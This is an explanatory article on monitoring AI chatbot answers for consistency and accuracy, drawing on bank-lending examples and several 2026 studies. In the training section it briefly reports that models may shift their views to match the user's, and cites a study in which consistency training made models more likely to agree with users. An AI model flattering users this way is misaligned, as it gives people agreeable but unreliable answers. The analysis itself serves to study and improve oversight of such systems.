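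A monitoring scheme also needs to control the source documents used in prompts. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested five models on banking tasks. In one task, software searched the annual reports of three US banks and added the most relevant passages to the prompt. If the software returns the same passages in a different order, the model receives a different prompt, and any change in its answer can look like random variation. After running into this problem in earlier tests, Khatchadourian and Franco began sorting passages by relevance, breaking ties by the section of the report and then by passage number. They also log the version of every document so that an auditor can repeat a run months later, even if the bank has since replaced the file.

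### Text drift and factual drift

Khatchadourian and Franco call variation between runs "drift" and measure it in several ways. Text drift is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one output into another, divided by the length of the longer output. Two outputs show factual drift if they cite different sources or if their numbers still differ after software removes commas and standardises percentages and signs. A third measure is how often a yes-or-no decision flips, a form of conclusion variation.

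Text drift can be high when factual drift is low, and the reverse. "Earns $4,200 a month after tax" and "net monthly income stands at $4,200" have high text drift but no factual drift. Changing $4,200 to $5,200 in a 50-character sentence gives a text drift of only 0.02, but makes the income wrong by $1,000.

The measure of factual drift does not cover facts that are neither numbers nor citations, such as whether an applicant is employed or self-employed. It also does not count numerical differences of up to 5 percent, a tolerance taken from accounting practice. Incomes of $4,200 and $4,400 therefore count as the same, but repayments of $1,500 are 35.7 percent of the first and 34.1 percent of the second, on opposite sides of the bank's 35 percent limit. Khatchadourian and Franco's own example of a serious change, from $1.00 million to $1.05 million, is exactly 5 percent, so their formula would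 not count it as drift. A tolerance should depend on how close the figure is to a threshold that affects the decision.

The study drew 16 runs per condition, 480 in all. The table gives the share of identical outputs at temperature zero.

| Model | Questions on annual reports | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
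| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Khatchadourian and Franco sort the models into three tiers by these figures. They recommend the two small models for regulated work, including credit decisions, and rate GPT-OSS-120B as non-compliant. But the tiers depend on whether repeated runs produce identical text, so a model that reports the same facts in different words each run would be placed in the bottom tier, even though the study has a separate measure for factual drift.

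The tiers also leave out accuracy. Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge that "we measure repeatability, not correctness". They check that the database queries produce known totals and that the summaries contain a required disclaimer, but neither check affects a model's tier. A small model that misread a payslip the same way 16 times would reach the top tier and qualify for credit decisions. The results are good evidence that these two small models repeat their answers under these settings, but weak evidence for the paper's broader claim that large models are unsuitable. Only one model was known to have more than 100 billion parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter model matched the small ones on two of the three tasks.

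### Reference answers with dates

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) describes a scheme that scores factuality and consistency separately. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and judged the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Factuality is whether the claims are accurate, and consistency is whether a chatbot gives "materially the same answer" over time and when the question is asked in different ways. A chatbot that gives the same outdated figure every day can therefore do well on consistency and badly on factuality.

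The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive political ones. One error that Full Fact found shows why each reference answer should state the period for which it holds. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken office in July. An answer key written in June would have marked that answer as correct.

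A monitoring scheme should count a changed answer as variation over time only if the reference answer stayed the same. A chatbot that switched from naming Starmer to naming Burnham at the July handover would have been right every day, so its change should not count. If it had kept naming Starmer, it would have been wrong from then on despite being perfectly consistent.

The reference must also define its period precisely. One question asked how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. On 4 August, Gemini subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the 2026 total up to 1 August, 14,526, and answered 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the result includes arrivals on 1 August, so finding the error requires an official figure for January to June.

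Asking a chatbot the same question once a day does not show whether a changed answer comes from a model update or from ordinary variation between runs. TRT Haber reports that several chatbots, asked what year England last won a major football trophy, gave the correct answer, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. If a chatbot has an 80 percent chance of answering 2025 each time, it has a 79 percent chance of giving some other answer at least once in a week of daily questions, even without an update. Asking ten times on Sunday and ten times on Monday would help separate the two explanations.

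Chatbots that search the web may also vary in their answers because the pages they find can change from one day to the next. In an August 2026 article, Full Fact listed mistakes it had identified in chatbots' answers before publishing its own articles on the claims. Once a correction is online, a chatbot may find it and answer correctly even though its model hasn't changed. For these systems, the log should include the pages each run retrieved.

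### What to do with each kind of answer

On test questions with reference answers, every result can be classified as stable or variable and as right or wrong. In ordinary use, nobody has yet checked the answer, so the monitoring software can detect only whether it is stable. The bank therefore has to act first on stability and then on the result of a check.

| | Before a check | If the most common answer is right | If the most common answer is wrong |
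|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | Release it, but put a random share into an audit | Leave the system as it is | Look for the cause in the prompt, the documents or the model, and hold similar answers until it is fixed |
| **Variable** | Hold it for a check, starting with the costliest decisions | Use the majority answer, and clarify the question or rule if conclusions differ | Discard the majority answer, use the checked one, and send similar questions to a person |

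Software can do part of the work of handling variable answers. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt five times and computed the entropy of the final answers. When the entropy exceeded a threshold, the system either declined to answer or asked the model to try again step by step. Across 130 prompts and four models, the AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was 0.96 on prompts that required a certain format, such as a list of exactly three items, and 0.66 on multiple-choice questions. Retrying only the flagged prompts gave about the same accuracy as retrying all of them, with fewer tokens.

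It is sensible to use variation to direct extra computation to the answers most likely to need it. But unanimous answers have an entropy of zero, so the system releases them whatever the threshold. Finding stable errors therefore requires an audit that selects answers regardless of their entropy.

Staff must choose the answers to check at random from the stable group. If they check only the answers that customers complain about, they will find errors but cannot tell how common errors are among the rest. The checker should not know whether an answer was stable, because ten matching runs can make a wrong figure look trustworthy. A second model can help choose extra answers to check, but staff should count those separately.

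### An update that makes a system more consistent and less accurate

Suppose the bank tests its system on 100 questions with reference answers, once before and once after a model update. An alarm flags every question on which the system's two answers differ in meaning.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | 70 | 68 |
| Stable and wrong | 10 | 20 |
| Variable, majority right | 15 | 8 |
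| Variable, majority wrong | 5 | 4 |
| **Stability** | 80% | 88% |
| **Majority correctness** | 85% | 76% |
| Questions flagged | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong majorities flagged | 5 of 15 | 4 of 24 |
| Wrong answers among those not flagged | 12.5% | 22.7% |

The update made the answers more stable but less accurate, so someone who monitored only variation would welcome it. Stability rose by eight percentage points, and staff had 12 flagged answers to check instead of 20. The alarm's precision also improved, since a third of the flagged majority answers were wrong after the update, compared with a quarter before. But the number of wrong majority answers rose from 15 to 24, and the share of them that the alarm caught fell from a third to a sixth. The error rate rose most among released answers, nearly one in four of which were wrong after the update.

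If the bank monitored only majority correctness, it would notice the fall from 85 to 76 percent but might choose the wrong remedy. Taking a majority vote over more runs cannot correct the 20 stable errors, which make up most of the problem. The bank needs to know which cell grew before it decides what to fix.

The monitoring scheme also needs to compare the old and new versions question by question, because totals don't show how many answers changed in each direction. If nine questions went from right to wrong and none went the other way, the update almost certainly did harm, since chance would produce such a one-sided result only about once in 250 tests. If 20 questions went from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right, the net change would still be nine, but chance would produce a difference at least that large about 15 percent of the time, so the bank should test more questions before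 it rejects the new version.

In ordinary use the bank has no reference answers and must estimate the error rate from its audit. Suppose 100 new answers split in the same way as the test did after the update. Staff check all 12 variable answers and find four wrong majorities, then check a random 20 of the 88 stable answers and find five errors. Each group has to count in proportion to its share of all answers:

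estimated error rate = 0.88 × 5/20 + 0.12 × 4/12 = 26 percent.

The true rate in this example is 24 percent. Pooling the checks would give 9 out of 32, or 28 percent, because variable answers make up more than a third of the checked answers but only 12 percent of all answers.

If 10 of 80 stable answers are wrong, as before the update, an audit of 20 of them has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. That is enough to show that stable errors exist, but not that the error rate has risen. An audit this size would find an average of 2.5 errors before the update and 4.5 after it, and chance could easily produce that difference. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 12.5 to 22.7 percent, by the usual statistical standard, the bank would need to check roughly 210 stable answers from each version. A small bank could spread these checks over several weeks, provided the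 version stays the same.

### What a joint score hides

Some tests combine consistency and correctness in one number. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a test of 544 elementary prompts, some with images, covering 20 basic abilities. It measures whether a model can solve a task and slight variations of it every time, not just once. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. LSDI's *Humanity’s First Exam* (2026), an article in Italian, dates the launch to 24 November and points out that the test is Google DeepMind's own project, not an independent evaluation.

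Unlike a pure measure of consistency, this kind of score gives a model no credit for repeating a wrong answer. It also suits users who ask a simple question once and expect a right answer. But a model that fails a task once in four attempts and one that fails all four can both get no credit, so the score does not separate variable errors from stable ones.

Two invented models illustrate the difference. Each attempts every task four times, and a task counts as correct only if all four attempts are right. Model A is always right on 66 percent of the tasks and gives the same wrong answer every time on the rest. Model B has a 90 percent chance of being right on each attempt at every task, independently of its other attempts.

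| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with four right answers | 66% | 66% |
| Right answers among all attempts | 66% | 90% |
| Right answers after a vote over three runs | 66% | 97% |

Both models have a joint score of 66 percent, but a majority vote would nearly solve Model B's problem and would not help Model A. A developer who saw only the joint score would not know whether to pay for more runs or look for missing knowledge.

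A joint score can also understate a decline. In the bank's test, the share of questions on which every run was right fell only from 70 to 68 percent, while majority correctness fell by nine points. Most of the new stable errors replaced variable answers, which the joint score had not counted before the update either. Publishing the joint score together with the share of tasks that got the same wrong answer in every run would show the change.

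Changes to the questions could also affect the score. Google is running a competition until 15 December for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Adding such questions keeps the test difficult but lowers the scores of models that have not changed. Comparisons over time therefore have to use a fixed version of the question set.

### Training models to be consistent

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should also try to remove variation through training. Ordinary training judges each answer on its own, so it can miss faults that appear only when answers are compared. For instance, a model that shifts its view to match the user's may give two users answers that each seem reasonable but contradict each other.

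Pres and colleagues propose adding a score for sets of related answers. In the simplest version, a function φ equals 0 if two answers are consistent and −1 if they are not, and training maximises

usual objective + λ × average of φ,

where λ sets the weight of consistency. They argue that judging whether two answers agree is often much easier than producing the right answer. It also often requires no reference answers, so developers could train on many more questions than experts could ever label.

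The proposal is strongest when it links different questions. Suppose a model gives an applicant's monthly income as $5,200 in one answer and the annual income as $50,400 in another. These conflict, since $50,400 a year is $4,200 a month. Suppose also that the annual figure is correct. Training the model to reconcile the two answers could correct the monthly figure, but it could also make the annual figure false, because a contradiction shows that something is wrong but not which answer to change.

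For repeated answers to one question, consistency alone is an even weaker guide. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the model gives the right one with probability p. Two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average of φ is −2p(1 − p). This is highest, at 0, when the model is always right or always wrong. If p is 0.4, the average is −0.48, and the easiest way to raise it is to lower p. Training on φ alone would therefore push the model towards giving the wrong answer every time. An alarm on variation could have flagged the answer before this training, but would not detect the error once it was stable.

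Compression can have a similar effect. In *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, Flouro and Chadwick (2026) removed about a third of the parameters from a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, while training it to imitate a larger one. They then asked for the largest planet in ten different wordings, with random sampling turned off. The original model's answers included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and no answer appeared more than twice. The compressed model gave the wrong answer "the largest planet is the sun" six times, which raised agreement from 0.2 to 0.6.

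That example is not typical of the study, in which compression lowered average agreement on factual questions overall from 0.44 to 0.23. Flouro and Chadwick, who work for a company that develops the compression method, still draw a sound rule from it, never to improve stability without also measuring accuracy. Pres and colleagues cite more direct evidence, a 2026 study by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with users. Those models were built for controlled experiments, so the finding shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is in commercial products.

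Pres and colleagues accept that a model could satisfy a consistency measure with useless answers, such as ones so cautious that they never contradict each other. They say developers should combine consistency training with the usual training, which rewards good answers, or limit how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour. They don't claim that models should be perfectly consistent, and they leave open when consistency training helps and when it makes models too rigid.

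The same example shows when the reply holds. If a developer has the reference answer and rewards the model for being right, the objective becomes p − 2λp(1 − p). At p = 0.4, raising p now improves the objective as long as λ is below 2.5. If λ is below 0.5, raising p improves it from any starting value. A moderate weight on consistency is therefore safe for questions with reliable reference answers. Without a reference answer, the objective loses its first term, and optimising φ still pushes the model towards whichever answer is already more common. The reply then depends on whether training on the labelled questions also teaches the model the right answers to the others. Helpfulness ratings are a weaker safeguard than reference answers because raters can prefer a confident falsehood.

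Consistency training can still be worthwhile when most majorities are right. Suppose the bank's original system had been trained to give its majority answer every time, instead of receiving the update described earlier. The 100 questions would then have 85 stable right answers and 15 stable errors, so majority correctness would stay at 85 percent. Customers would get the benefit of a majority vote from a single run. But the alarm, which used to catch 5 of the 15 wrong majorities, would catch none, so the bank would have to find all 15 by checking stable answers.
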